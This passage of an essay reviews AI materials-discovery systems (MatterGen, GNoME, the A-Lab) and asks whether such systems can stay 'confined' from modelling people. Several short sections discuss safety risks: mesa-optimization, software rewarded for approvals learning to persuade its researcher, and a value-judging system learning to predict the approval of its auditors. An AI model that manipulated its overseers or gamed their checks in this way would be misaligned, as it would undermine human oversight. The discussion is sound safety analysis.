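The network learns to reverse all of this damage together. To generate a crystal, the program starts with blank atoms at random positions in a random cell and applies the network many times. For the positions, a simplified version of the rule in the preprint *MatterGen* (2023) is

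xₜ₋₁ = xₜ + (σₜ² − σₜ₋₁²) s_θ(xₜ, t) + noise,

where σₜ is the amount of damage at step t and s_θ, the network's output, points toward arrangements that are more probable in the training data. Zeni and colleagues checked 1,024 of the resulting crystals with DFT. About 75 percent had an energy no more than 0.1 eV per atom above the hull, which was their standard for stability, but only 3 percent fell below the hull.

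To steer the generator, the developers add small trainable modules to each layer of the network and train it further on crystals labeled with a property. At each step of generation, the program then compares the network's output with the target, c, and without it, and exaggerates the difference:

s = s_θ(x) + γ [s_θ(x, c) − s_θ(x)].

If one component of the output is 0.2 without the target and 0.5 with it, setting γ to 2 gives 0.8.

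Microsoft's announcement of MatterGen calls these inputs "prompts of the design requirements", but they are not sentences. The prompt for a very stiff crystal is the number 400, its bulk modulus in gigapascals (GPa), which measures how strongly a material resists compression from all sides. Only two of the 5,000 labeled crystals were that stiff. Limited to 180 DFT calculations of the property, MatterGen found 106 new, stable structures above 400 GPa, compared with 40 from screening a list of candidates. The prompt does not specify whether the crystal is for a drill bit or a watch glass, and that information would not help the network reach 400 GPa.

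### Making one of the designs

Zeni and colleagues also tried to make some of the designs. They generated 8,192 candidates for each of four bulk modulus targets and filtered them for novelty, stability and the presence of oxygen. Experts picked four of the 75 that remained, and the laboratory succeeded in making one, the tantalum chromium oxide TaCr₂O₆.

| Bulk modulus of TaCr₂O₆ | GPa |
|---|---|
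| Target | 200 |
| DFT value for the generated structure | 222 |
| Average estimate from four measurements | 158 ± 11 |
| Highest of the four | 169 |

The paper describes the measured value as within 20 percent of the target. That is true of the highest estimate, which is 15.5 percent too low, but the average is 21 percent too low. Zeni and colleagues preferred the highest because their powder sample probably contained gaps, which would make it seem softer. They also did not measure the bulk modulus K directly. They pressed a small tip into the sample to find its Young's modulus E, which describes stretching in one direction, and converted it with

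K = E / [3(1 − 2ν)],

where ν, the Poisson ratio, describes how much a material narrows when stretched. They took ν = 0.30 from DFT, so K is E divided by 1.2. If the real ratio were 0.25, the average estimate would drop from 158 to about 126 GPa. The result is encouraging, but part of the agreement comes from a calculation.

Whether the compound is new is in dispute. Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, argues that the laboratory made a slightly different version of a material first reported in 1971. In the known material, tantalum and chromium atoms occupy the same kind of site at random, in equal numbers. DFT programs cannot easily handle such disorder, so databases often contain ordered versions in which each site has a definite element. A generator trained on such databases can propose another ordered version that looks like a new compound.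 Juelsholt found three ordered versions of the known material in MatterGen's training data, and the disordered original in the larger set that Zeni and colleagues used to check for novelty.

He also reanalyzed their public X-ray data. Their analysis had set the thermal motion of the atoms to zero, which is physically impossible and can distort the estimated composition. With realistic motion, he estimated 43 percent tantalum and 57 percent chromium on the metal sites, closer to the known half-and-half compound than to the one-third tantalum in TaCr₂O₆. He cautions that his estimate could be wrong because the paper did not describe the X-ray instrument.

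Juelsholt did not contact Zeni and colleagues before publishing his criticism, but they had already made their case for novelty in the journal's *Peer Review File* (2025). A referee had questioned whether the formula was plausible, since six oxygen atoms with a charge of 2− require the metals to supply 12+. Tantalum normally supplies 5+, which leaves 7+ for two chromium atoms. The researchers then took X-ray spectra of the sample and found chromium with charges of both 3+ and 4+, as the formula requires. But Juelsholt's composition would also contain both, in a ratio of about three to one, so finding the two charges does not show which composition is correct.

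Juelsholt's evidence that the material belongs to a known family is strong. In his abstract he calls it identical to the earlier compound, although he acknowledges in the text that nobody had reported the exact composition TaCr₂O₆. He is less convincing when he faults MatterGen for not proposing the known compound, which has a higher reported bulk modulus (181 GPa). The developers asked for a value near 200 GPa, not the highest possible, and they deliberately filtered out known materials.

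This mistake was about atoms, which matters for confinement. An outsider found it by reanalyzing a measurement, and there is no sign that MatterGen had learned what would impress a chemist.

### Supply risk as a fixed number

Stiffness is a property of matter, but supply risk is a fact about people. Many strong magnets contain rare-earth elements, which come from few countries. To look for alternatives, Zeni and colleagues gave MatterGen two targets: a high magnetic density and a low Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), a measure of how concentrated a market is. IFP Energies nouvelles, a French energy research institute, defines the index for a metal as the sum of the squared market shares of the producing countries:

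HHI = Σ sᵢ²,

with each share sᵢ in percent. If three countries produce 70, 20 and 10 percent of a metal, its index is 4,900 + 400 + 100 = 5,400. A single producer would give the maximum of 10,000, and eight equal producers would give 1,250, the value that Zeni and colleagues requested.

A compound contains several elements, so it needs a combined score. One simple method is to average the elements' scores by mass. If an alloy is 80 percent an element with an index of 1,000 and 20 percent the metal with an index of 5,400, its score is 1,880. Cutting the metal with the higher index to 5 percent lowers the score to 1,220. A generator can learn this relationship from labeled crystals, just as it learns which elements make a crystal heavy.

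MatterGen learned to meet both targets. When Zeni and colleagues asked only for high magnetic density, cobalt and gadolinium were common in the results. Both elements almost disappeared after they added the HHI target, while magnetic density stayed high.

The index summarizes decisions by mining companies, investors and governments, so the trained network contains information about people, but it does not need a model of them. If the developers renamed the index "quantity Q" and deleted every reference to countries, training would produce the same network. The network could not infer why cobalt has a high score, and its output would still avoid cobalt if a dozen countries opened new mines after training.

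A stricter form of confinement, favored by some supporters, would rule out even this table. It would train an AI only on data that would be equally likely in a world where different beings had built it. DFT energies might pass that test, at least for a given crystal, but production shares would not, because they depend on Earth's geology and political history. Excluding them would deprive engineers of a useful constraint and add very little protection, since a short list of scores would barely help an AI predict or manipulate anyone.

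More practically, the index may not measure what engineers care about. The 2023 preprint credits the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission with the rule that a score below 1,500 means low supply risk. According to IFP Energies nouvelles, this threshold comes from competition law, where it marks an unconcentrated market, and researchers have never properly validated it for metals. Bucciarelli, Hache and Mignon (2024), in *Evaluating criticality of strategic metals*, ask whether the index and its usual thresholds are still relevant. A metal can also score 5,400 whether its dominant producer is a close ally or a country at war.

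Specialists can include more factors in the number. Gaultois (2013), whose review Zeni and colleagues cite for the threshold, used known reserves as well as production. The British Geological Survey's *Risk List 2015* (2015) also considered the political stability of producing countries and how much of a metal comes as a by-product of mining something else. Scoring political stability takes a lot of human judgment, but specialists do this beforehand, and the generator still receives one number per element.

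### When a requirement becomes a forecast

A fixed table describes the world at one time. A company that plans to build a magnet factory may care more about supply risk ten years from now, which depends on what producers do in the meantime. Their decisions can change the index considerably even if the ore and the magnet stay the same. With shares of 70, 20 and 10 percent, the index is 5,400. If higher demand leads the smallest producer to double its output, the index falls to about 4,710. If the largest producer instead cuts its prices and drives the other two out of business, the index rises to 10,000.

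Written as a formula, the fixed version of the risk of a material x is

R(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ(x) hᵢ,

where wᵢ is the share of element i in the material and hᵢ is its score in the table. In the forecast version, hᵢ becomes hᵢ(a), where a stands for the actions of producers, governments and rival companies. Those actions may also depend on x, since a successful new magnet changes demand for the elements in it. A system trained to predict R would then score better if it could predict how a mine owner will respond to a competitor. This is an incentive to model people, and Hubinger and colleagues' argument that modeling people encourages mesa-optimization would apply to such a system.

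The same distinction applies to other requirements:

| Requirement | Fixed constraint | Forecast of people |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Today's price of each element | Prices after rivals adopt the same material |
| Toxicity | A list of banned elements or a maximum dose | Whether a government will ban another element |
| Factory equipment | The highest temperature of the existing furnaces | Whether manufacturers would pay for new ones |
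| Certification | The pass mark in a written test | Whether an inspector will accept unusual evidence |
| User preference | A range of measured color or stiffness | Which finish customers will choose next year |

Toxicity is the easiest of these to separate from people's decisions. A system may need to predict how a compound affects human cells, but that is a physical response that does not depend on anyone's opinion. People only have to decide how much harm is acceptable. User preference is the hardest, because a range of measured stiffness is only a stand-in for whether customers will like the product. If their tastes change, the range will be wrong even if every measurement is correct.

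Factory constraints are often easy to express as design targets. Chipmakers already use hafnium oxide in transistors, so a material made of similar elements is more likely to fit into an existing production line. *AI-driven Inverse Design of Complex Oxide Thin Films for Semiconductor Devices* (2026) used MatterGen to generate crystals containing only hafnium, zirconium and oxygen, with an energy near 0.1 eV per atom above the hull. Requesting the most stable crystal would have been a mistake, because the useful form is ferroelectric and typically lies about 0.05 eV above the most stable one. The researchers needed to know this to choose a sensible target, but they gave MatterGen only the three elements and an energy.

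Critics of confinement reply that such examples are too small, and that an AI has to know about the current economy to improve a real technology. An AI asked for a faster processor would need to know how today's chip factories work, which tools are for sale and how existing software uses a processor. It would also need a description of what counts as a working processor, and probably a conversation with engineers about which compromises they would accept. A more capable system might go on to design the factory, negotiate with suppliers and apply for permits. Only a few narrow parts of this work would be the same in a world with a different economy, so a confined system would perform much worse.

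The critics are right about whole technologies such as wind turbines, but a magnet is only one part of a turbine. Their list mixes facts that people can write down, such as a furnace's temperature limits, with behavior that somebody has to predict, such as a supplier's next move in a negotiation. Engineers could handle the negotiations themselves and have a confined system search for the material. This would be slower wherever the two affect each other. For example, a supplier's offer might make a different alloy worthwhile, and the engineers would then have to write a new target and start again.

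### Errors in the predictor and gaps in the target

A fixed target can also fail because a search finds materials that only appear to meet it. One cause is error in the predictor that scores the candidates. Suppose 10,000 crystals all have a true bulk modulus of 200 GPa, and the predictor's errors are random with a standard deviation of 20 GPa. The highest prediction will average about 277 GPa, though that crystal is no stiffer than the rest. With only 100 crystals, the highest prediction would average about 250 GPa, so the overestimate grows with the size of the search.

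When the crystals really do differ, part of the winner's lead is genuine. If the true values have a standard deviation of τ and the errors one of σ, and both follow bell curves, the average error of a crystal with prediction p is

[σ² / (σ² + τ²)] × (p − average prediction).

With τ = 40 and σ = 20, a fifth of the top candidate's apparent lead is error. The search still helps, but engineers should expect its best candidates to be somewhat worse than they appear.

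Real errors are often systematic, because a whole class of materials can share the same one. Zeni and colleagues calculated magnetic density on the assumption that every crystal was ferromagnetic, meaning that the magnetic moments of its atoms all point the same way. In an antiferromagnet, neighboring moments point in opposite directions and cancel. According to the *Peer Review File*, the researchers looked up measurements for known magnetic materials that MatterGen had rediscovered. The measurements they found agreed with the assumption except in one case, CaMn₄Fe₃O₁₂, which is antiferromagnetic. Its calculated magnetic density was close to the target, but its actual magnetic density is lower.

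One case does not show that MatterGen favors such errors. A search that rewarded the highest calculated value would be more prone to them, because its score would not penalize antiferromagnets. Researchers can reduce these errors by calculating the energy of several magnetic arrangements and using the arrangement with the lowest energy. This takes more computing time but no further information about people.

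A different problem arises when the target omits properties the material needs. Zeni and colleagues point out that a practical permanent magnet needs high coercivity, which is resistance to losing its magnetization, as well as high magnetic density, and that it must stay magnetic at its working temperature. A referee added that coercivity depends partly on the size and arrangement of the grains in the finished metal, which a repeating cell of 20 atoms cannot represent. A generator could therefore meet both numbers in its target without producing a usable magnet.

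No DFT calculation can determine the missing numbers, because they depend on how the magnet will be used. A magnet on a refrigerator door stays near room temperature, while one in a car's motor can get hotter than boiling water. Somebody has to know which product the magnet is for, how long it must last and how much coercivity the buyer would give up for a lower price. Each repair adds some human judgment to the target, although it may still enter the generator as one more number.

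MatterGen's developers revised their test for novelty several times. They first counted a crystal as new if it was missing from their reference database. After a referee objected, they added 117,652 disordered crystals and wrote a program to recognize ordered versions of them. The improved test still classed MoCr₂O₆ as new. Another referee pointed out that chemists had made it under high pressure in the 1970s, although the database did not list it. Juelsholt then challenged the novelty of TaCr₂O₆. Because "new" means new to people, a perfect test would need a complete record of what people have made, and specialists keep finding gaps in the existing record.

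This is one reason to doubt that a few numbers can replace expertise. Smit and Garcia (2026), in *The data-only illusion in materials discovery*, argue that AI has to be combined with deep chemical insight before its predictions can become real materials, because data are scarce and synthesis is complex. Their argument allows chemists to supply that insight after the generator has run, as Zeni and colleagues did by inspecting the last 75 candidates.

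### Learning researchers' preferences

Software can also handle an incomplete target by learning what the researchers want. *Overcoming Roadblocks for Implementing AI/ML Methods for Materials Advancement* (Warren, Tavazza and colleagues, 2026) describes the development of new materials as an optimization problem with several objectives. An autonomous laboratory can measure an alloy's strength and cost, but the measurements do not determine how much money a given gain in strength is worth. Researchers often find it hard to put a number on this, though they can usually say which of two alloys they prefer.

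Software can infer the rate from such choices. Suppose a researcher compares three alloys:

| Alloy | Strength (megapascals) | Cost per kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | $10 |
| B | 560 | $16 |
| C | 530 | $11 |

If she prefers A to B, 60 extra megapascals are worth less than $6 to her, or less than 10 cents each. If she prefers C to A, 30 extra megapascals are worth more than $1, or more than 3.3 cents each. Together, the two answers put her exchange rate between 3.3 and 10 cents per megapascal.

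People are not perfectly consistent, so the software usually treats each choice as evidence and not as proof. A common formula is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−[u(A) − u(B)])),

where u is an estimated score for how much the researcher values each alloy. When the two scores are equal, the predicted chance is 50 percent. When A's score is higher by 2, it is about 88 percent. The software adjusts u to fit the answers so far, then picks the next experiment or the next question.

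This program is a human model, though it can be a very limited one. In the alloy example, it contains one number about one researcher and could predict only what she would say about strength and cost.

The risk depends largely on what the developers reward, as with the cathode proposals that engineers rate. A program that asks questions to reduce its uncertainty about u gains nothing by changing the researcher's mind, but one rewarded for each approval could gain by learning what persuades her.

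A search can also exploit errors in a learned preference. If the researcher has compared only alloys between 400 and 600 megapascals, the software may extrapolate that she values extra strength just as much at 2,000. The search could then propose an extremely strong alloy that shatters when dropped. She would reject it, and the software would have to be trained on her preferences about brittleness. This is the same kind of repair as adding a number to a written target, except that the new information about her goes into the AI system itself.

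Developers can avoid learning preferences by having the software return a range of compromises. A material belongs on the Pareto front if no other candidate is at least as good on every objective and better on one. All three alloys in the table are on the front, because each stronger alloy also costs more. Zeni and colleagues reported the front for their magnets, with the magnetic density and supply-risk score of each structure. The people choosing among the finished candidates would decide how much magnetic density was worth a given reduction in supply risk, so the generator did not need that information.

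## Choosing what to synthesize

Software can now propose and score crystals far faster than anyone can make them, so most will never be made. In Popular Science's *Tony Stark would love this new experimental materials lab*, the Berkeley materials scientist Gerbrand Ceder explained that a lucky chemist may make a new compound in two weeks, while an unlucky one may have nothing after six months. Even at two weeks each, one chemist would need more than 14,000 years to make the about 380,000 crystals in the largest list of predictions.

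The choice matters for confinement because whether a crystal is worth making depends on people as well as on physics.

### GNoME's list of stable crystals

The list comes from GNoME (Graph Networks for Materials Exploration), a Google DeepMind project. Merchant and Cubuk (2023), in *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning*, announced 2.2 million new crystals, of which they described 380,000 as stable. GNoME worked in a loop:

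1. Programs produced candidate crystals, for example by swapping elements in known ones.
2. A graph neural network, which represents atoms as points and connects neighboring atoms with lines, predicted each candidate's energy. The researchers discarded candidates that looked unstable.
3. DFT calculated the energies of the rest.
4. The researchers added the DFT results to the training data and retrained the network before the next round.

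Graphcore Research's *Scaling Deep Learning for Materials Discovery*, a short summary of the method, describes this as active learning, which also guides many autonomous laboratories.

The two totals differ because the new crystals compete with one another. All 2.2 million had energies below the hull formed by previously known crystals, but only about 380,000 were on the hull recalculated with the new crystals included.

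GNoME's network learned from calculated energies rather than people's opinions of crystals, so it is about as close to agent-free as an interatomic potential. For the same reason, its list doesn't show which crystals people might want.

Laboratories have made only a small part of GNoME's list. The website LabIndex reports 736 structures, or about 0.2 percent of those predicted stable. That figure comes from the original 2023 paper and counts crystals that other researchers had made independently. It is evidence that some of the predictions were correct, but it does not include crystals that chemists have since made because of GNoME.

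### Novelty, credibility and utility

The chemists Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) judged the list by three standards in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*. A predicted compound should be credible, meaning that somebody could make it, and novel, meaning more than a trivial extension of known compounds. There should also be some evidence that it would be useful. Only credibility depends on the atoms alone, since novelty depends on what people have already made and utility on what they want.

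Cheetham and Seshadri looked through the first 250 entries in a public archive of about 2,000 GNoME crystals and found some hard to believe. One proposed compound of terbium, samarium and fluorine, TbSmF₃₀, contained whole fluorine molecules, some of them acting as bridges between metal atoms, which happens in no known fluoride.

They then picked ten crystals at random from the full list of 384,870 and found a known counterpart for every one. The known crystal was usually more symmetrical, because GNoME had assigned similar elements to separate sites, while in a real sample those elements would probably be mixed randomly across the sites. Ten is a small sample, but if fewer than about 74 percent of the list had known counterparts, all ten picks would have one less than 5 percent of the time.

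The entries that most clearly lacked a use were the more than 41,000, about 11 percent of the list, that contain radioactive elements such as actinium, promethium or plutonium. A ton of uranium yields less than a milligram of actinium, so new actinium compounds have almost no prospect of industrial use. Cheetham and Seshadri also declined to call the other entries "materials", because nobody had shown that they did anything useful. They had not found any strikingly novel compounds, though they expected the list to contain some. They thought the overall compositions were credible and the underlying approach was sound.

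When the news site 404 Media asked about the criticism, Google DeepMind stood by the paper's claims and pointed out that scientists had independently made hundreds of the predicted materials. This is a fair defense of the predictions' credibility, but it doesn't show that the materials are useful.

The actinium compounds support both sides of the debate about confinement. As critics of confinement would predict, GNoME listed thousands of them because its score didn't account for what people can use. But a one-line rule excluding radioactive elements would remove them, and the system that generates the crystals would still need no model of people.

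### How many of the crystals would be disordered

Many of GNoME's crystals, like MatterGen's TaCr₂O₆, may have substitutional disorder, meaning that similar elements share sites at random instead of occupying them in the ordered arrangement that DFT assumes.

Heat favors disorder. At temperature T, the stable arrangement is the one with the lowest free energy,

F = E − TS,

where E is the energy and S the entropy, which is larger when the atoms can be arranged in more ways. If two elements occupy a set of sites at random in proportions x and 1 − x, the mixing adds an entropy per site of

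S = −k [x ln x + (1 − x) ln(1 − x)],

where k is Boltzmann's constant. For an equal mixture at 1,000 °C, TS comes to about 0.076 eV per site. If half of the crystal's atoms are on such sites, disorder lowers the free energy by 0.038 eV per atom. An ordered arrangement that DFT puts 0.02 eV per atom below the disordered one would therefore be less stable in the furnace, even though it is more stable at absolute zero, where the calculation applies.

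To estimate how common the problem is, Johannes Margraf's group at the University of Bayreuth trained a neural network on 118,684 structures from the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), the main collection of measured inorganic crystals (Jakob, Walsh and colleagues, 2025, *Learning Crystallographic Disorder*). Given only a chemical formula, the network estimates the probability that the compound is disordered. It was right for 90 percent of the structures held back for testing, while always answering "ordered" would have been right for 65 percent.

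They applied the network to a version of the GNoME data with 554,054 crystals on or very near the hull. It classified 84 percent as disordered at a probability threshold of 50 percent, and 80 percent at a threshold of 70 percent. For the Materials Project's predictions, the figures were 47 and 39 percent.

Jakob and colleagues warned that the GNoME estimate has significant uncertainty, because GNoME's compositions are very different from those in the ICSD. The University of Bayreuth's press release, *New Study Reveals Limitations of AI-Based Material Prediction* (2025), omits that warning. A high figure is still plausible, because GNoME's list has many compounds of four or more elements, and among measured crystals such compounds are disordered more often than simpler ones. The network also classified nine of Cheetham and Seshadri's ten random picks as disordered, which agrees with what the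 two chemists had concluded by inspection.

A disordered compound can still be useful. Jakob and colleagues point out that the ordered version can give a rough estimate of its properties, and some researchers want disorder in battery cathodes. But a chemist who tries to make a predicted crystal will often end up with something else.

### How the A-Lab picked targets and recipes

The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory for inorganic powders, is the best-known attempt to make predicted compounds quickly. Berkeley Lab, which runs it, says researchers used some of GNoME's calculations alongside data from the Materials Project to test the facility. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes how the A-Lab worked.

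The search for targets began with compounds in the Materials Project that had no entry in the ICSD and were less than 0.01 eV per atom above the hull. The researchers then wrote rules to exclude:

- radioactive, toxic and exceedingly rare elements;
- classes of compound that are awkward to handle, such as sulfides;
- atoms with unusual charges, such as cobalt with a charge of 4+;
- compositions that already appeared in a standard handbook or in recipes collected from more than 24,000 papers.

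These rules left 432 candidates. Removing those that should react with air left 146, and the researchers picked 57 whose ingredients they could easily get. People therefore chose the compounds, partly through written rules and partly by hand. None of the rules concerned a compound's possible uses.

Software took over at the next stage, which was deciding how to make each target:

1. One program compared the target with compounds in a collection of 33,343 published recipes. It first suggested the most common ingredients, then those that chemists had used for the most similar compounds. Another program, trained on published heating data, suggested a temperature. Each target got up to five recipes in this way.
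2. Robots weighed and mixed the powders, heated them for four hours, ground up the product and measured its X-ray pattern.
3. A neural network identified the compounds in the pattern, and a second program estimated how much of the sample each one made up. If the target made up more than half, the software moved on.
4. If every recipe failed, a program called ARROWS3 planned new ones. It repeated a failed recipe at lower temperatures, starting 300 °C below the original, to find out which compounds formed on the way. It recorded which pairs of ingredients had reacted, and then looked for ingredients that would avoid wasteful reactions.

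A reaction is wasteful if it uses most of the available energy before the target forms, as Sun and David explained for Sr₂FeMoO₆. In the A-Lab's attempts to make CaFe₂P₂O₉, iron phosphate and calcium phosphate formed first and left only 0.008 eV per atom to drive the last step. ARROWS3 found ingredients that went through a different intermediate and left 0.077 eV per atom, which increased the yield by about 70 percent.

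Most of the A-Lab's successes came from imitating chemists. Recipes based on the literature produced 30 of the 36 compounds it made by its current count. ARROWS3 improved the yield of nine targets, including six that had not formed at all before. Only 30 percent of the 353 recipes produced their target. The recipes carry over some of chemists' habits, but the X-ray measurement shows whether each recipe worked, and ARROWS3 learns from the result.

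The A-Lab tried 57 targets in 17 days, or about 3.4 compounds a day. Trying 380,000 compounds at that rate would take about 310 years. This estimate is optimistic because the researchers had selected compounds that are stable in air and easy to handle.

### Objections to the A-Lab's results

The original 2023 article reported 41 new compounds from 58 targets. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) reexamined the X-ray data and concluded that none of the compounds was new. They found that about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known disordered compounds, not the ordered ones that DFT had predicted, and that most of the others had also appeared in the literature.

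Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues later accepted part of this in *Author Correction*. They explained that by "novel" they had meant new to the A-Lab's software, not necessarily new to science. They also reanalyzed the X-ray patterns by hand, which confirmed 36 of the successes and left four inconclusive. They removed one more compound because it had been included in the software's training data by mistake. These changes reduced the count from 41 of 58 to 36 of 57.

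The remaining disagreement is largely about definitions. Szymanski and colleagues count a target as made if the product has the right structure and overall composition, even when some of its atoms are disordered. Leeman and colleagues regard the disordered compound as a different material. The A-Lab succeeded 63 percent of the time by the looser definition, which is a real achievement for robots working with little help, but it discovered no new materials by the stricter one. The stricter definition matters more in a search for new materials, because remaking a known compound under a new name doesn't give people anything new to use.

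Software had judged the A-Lab's results, and, as with TaCr₂O₆, outside chemists challenged them by reanalyzing the X-ray data.

### A test with a strict definition of success

In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) at the University of Florida have since tried to make 34 three-element compounds that at least one of three large databases listed as stable or nearly stable. They counted only compounds that were really new. They melted the elements together with an electric arc and examined the products with X-rays. None of the targets came from GNoME, so the results bear on it only indirectly.

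Eight of the 34 formed either the predicted structure or another ordered structure with slightly higher energy. Three of those eight were already in the literature, and only three were compounds that nobody had reported in any form. Ten others formed disordered versions of the predicted structure, though for three of these the X-rays could not rule out the ordered structure. Most of the remaining targets separated into several compounds.

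Whether a crystal is listed as stable depends considerably on who calculated its stability. Of the 31 targets listed in more than one of the databases, 14 were stable according to one and unstable according to another.

Di Gianluca and colleagues then looked for features that distinguished the successes from the failures. Eleven targets met three conditions: Jakob and colleagues' network gave them less than a 20 percent chance of disorder, one particular database placed them below the hull, and an interatomic potential predicted that their structures would not collapse under small vibrations. Eight of the eleven formed, and none of the other 23 did. The researchers chose these conditions after seeing the results, so the rule will probably do less well on new compounds. But all three conditions concern atoms, and applying them requires no new DFT calculations.

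Chemists' judgment about where to look may also help a great deal. Di Gianluca and colleagues describe an earlier study in which Gautier and colleagues stayed within one family of compounds that chemists understand well. Fifteen of their 16 attempts produced the predicted structure. In another study, Narayan and colleagues searched among sulfides and selenides with no known relatives, and all 15 attempts failed. The successful targets also tended to be much further below the hull than those in the Florida test, which is another possible explanation for their success.

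### Synthesizability classifiers

Researchers would like software to make this judgment. A synthesizability classifier estimates how likely it is that chemists can make a proposed compound. *Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* (2025) and several other works apply machine learning to the problem.

The difficulty is that the training data include many compounds that chemists have made but hardly any that they cannot make. A compound may be missing from the databases because it is impossible to make, because somebody tried and did not report the failure, or because nobody has tried. A common solution is positive–unlabeled learning, which treats known compounds as positive examples and all others as unknown.

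Let s(x) be the probability that chemists can make compound x, and a(x) the probability that somebody has made and reported it, given that it can be made. As with the reported discoveries that Sourati and Evans forecast, the databases show only the product:

P(x is in a database) = s(x) × a(x).

Ranking compounds by this product gives the same order as ranking them by s(x) if a(x) is the same for every compound, as many positive–unlabeled methods assume. If a(x) is much higher for popular families, the classifier may rank a compound from one of them above a neglected compound that chemists are more likely to be able to make, because its ranking then reflects what chemists choose to make more than what they can make.

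The history of the ICSD suggests that a(x) varies enormously. Nguyen, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Computed materials proposals depart from the structural memory of experimental discovery*, grouped 167,500 of its entries into families with similar structures and tracked the families over time. About 83 percent of new formulas fell into an existing family. In the 1930s, 40 percent of entries were the first in a new family, but by the 2010s fewer than 3 percent were.

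Nguyen and colleagues think chemists have good reason to stay close to what they know, because a compound is hard to make without related ones as stepping stones. If so, closeness to known compounds partly reflects chemistry, and using it in a classifier is justified. They also found that the targets the A-Lab made tended to be closer to known structures than those with inconclusive results, although they could check only 42 of the 57 targets.

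Other parts of the same history depend more on what researchers were paying attention to. One family of copper-oxide superconductors has 378 entries, none of them published before 1986. That year, Georg Bednorz and Karl Alexander Müller reported superconductivity in a copper oxide, and chemists then added about 22 members a year to the family. The compounds were no easier to make in 1987 than in 1985. A classifier trained in 1985 would have had no examples from the family, and might have given these compounds low scores just before they became some of the most studied materials in physics.

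The same problem arises for proposals by AI. Nguyen and colleagues mapped known structures from the entries up to 2010 and checked how many later crystals fell within established families. About 61 percent of the crystals that experimenters later reported did, compared with 36 percent of a public sample of 5,000 GNoME crystals. The figure for the Materials Project's unmade compounds was also 36 percent, so the lower share is a feature of calculated proposals in general, not only those by AI. None of the 5,000 GNoME formulas matched any that chemists had reported since 1980. A classifier that favors familiar compounds would rank most of the GNoME crystals low, whether they are impossible or merely unfamiliar. Nguyen and colleagues therefore offer their measure as a way to set priorities, not as a probability of success.

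A classifier for disorder has less of this problem. Chemists chose which compounds to make, and so which ones it learns from, but its training labels record how the atoms in each sample were arranged, which no chemist decided. In the Florida test, the network had given 14 targets a probability of disorder above 50%, and none of them clearly formed the ordered structure.

Experimenters could test how much of a synthesizability score reflects chemistry by randomly choosing compounds with high and low scores, from both popular and neglected families, and trying to make them all. If the scores predicted success as well in neglected families as in popular ones, the classifier would have learned mainly chemistry. A robotic laboratory could also produce better training data, because it records its failures. If a random rule picked the targets, a(x) would no longer depend on what chemists find interesting.

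### Three ways to choose

Even a perfect synthesizability classifier would leave most of the choice open, because far more compounds can be made than anyone could use. Researchers can choose for themselves, apply a fixed rule, or let an AI system judge which compounds are worth making.

When **people pick**, the software needs no information about what they want. The A-Lab's researchers picked targets this way, and so did the experts who chose four of MatterGen's final 75 candidates to try in the laboratory. Picking takes time, and the choices will reflect the habits that Jia and colleagues found in chemists' selection of amines. But at its current speed the A-Lab would need about 1,200 targets a year, which a small group could select with some care.

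A **fixed rule** can work much faster. One example is expected information gain, which favors the experiment that should most reduce uncertainty about some question θ:

IG(x) = H(θ) − E[H(θ | result of x)],

where H is the entropy of the current beliefs, measured in bits. Suppose a compound has an even chance of forming, and its result would tell researchers nothing about any other compound. Trying it yields 1 bit. If the chance of forming is 90 percent, trying it yields only 0.47 bits, because the result is less of a surprise.

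The rule's choice depends on θ, however. Suppose researchers want to know whether a family of 500 related candidates tends to be ordered or disordered, and consider both equally likely. Testing one typical member would give the right answer for the family 95 percent of the time. The test yields about 0.71 bits, less than the 1 bit from the unrelated compound, but that information applies to 500 candidates. If θ is the behavior of the family, the rule selects the typical member, and the unrelated compound scores zero.

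The formula gives a bit of information about actinium compounds the same value as a bit about battery cathodes, so researchers have to choose which question to ask. They can do this by limiting the list of candidates or giving some families more weight, as they do when they write design targets. After that, the program only needs to calculate and has no reason to predict what anyone would like.

The third possibility is a **system that judges what is worth making**. It would estimate something like

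V(x) = s(x) × u(x) − c(x),

where s is the chance of success, u is the value of having the material and c is the cost of trying. If researchers supply u as a table of numbers, this is another fixed rule. A system that works out u for itself has to represent human interests. A material that is both transparent and electrically conducting is valuable largely because people want touch screens, and nothing in its band structure reveals that.

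| What makes the choice | What the software needs to know about people | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Nothing | Slow, and subject to habit |
| A fixed rule | Only what researchers put into the list, the question and the weights | Wastes experiments when researchers leave something out |
| A system that judges worth | What people value, including in new situations | Hard to check, and may learn to please its judges |

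Only the third option needs a model of human interests, and it loses the domain's main safety advantage. A DFT calculation or an X-ray pattern can show that a predicted structure is wrong, but not that a material wasn't worth making. The training signal would have to come from experts' ratings, citations or sales, all of which reward a system for predicting people. Kumar and Garrabrant's independent audit would no longer be available, because the system would have learned to predict the approval of the people checking its choices.

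Speed is the strongest argument for the third option, since researchers who cannot look at each candidate may want software that selects candidates as they would. But they can also write better rules. The A-Lab's rules and air-stability check reduced a large database to 146 candidates without modeling anyone's judgment, and a few more rules about use could have narrowed the list further. The case for the third option is stronger when researchers are looking for uses that nobody has thought of, because they cannot write rules for those in advance.

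### Who chooses in newer laboratories

In December 2025, Google DeepMind announced that it would open an automated materials laboratory in the UK in 2026. It said that robots would make and test hundreds of materials a day, that the laboratory would be closely integrated with its Gemini models, and that a multidisciplinary team of researchers would oversee the work. It listed superconductors, batteries, solar cells and computer chips among the uses. People have therefore set the purposes, but DeepMind did not say in the announcement who or what would select each compound.

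At 300 compounds a day, the laboratory would need about three and a half years to try as many compounds as GNoME listed, compared with 310 years at the A-Lab's rate. A researcher who reviewed every target during an eight-hour day would have about a minute and a half for each. In practice, people in such a laboratory would have to approve rules for choosing targets, approve targets in batches, or let Gemini choose.

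Radical AI, a start-up in New York, describes a similar loop, in which software proposes materials, a robotic laboratory makes and tests them, and the results guide the next proposals. The company has aimed some of this work at alloys for hypersonic flight. Here too, people pick the use and software makes many of the smaller choices. The software does not need a model of human interests for this, but a language model such as Gemini already has one.

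## Language-model agents in materials research

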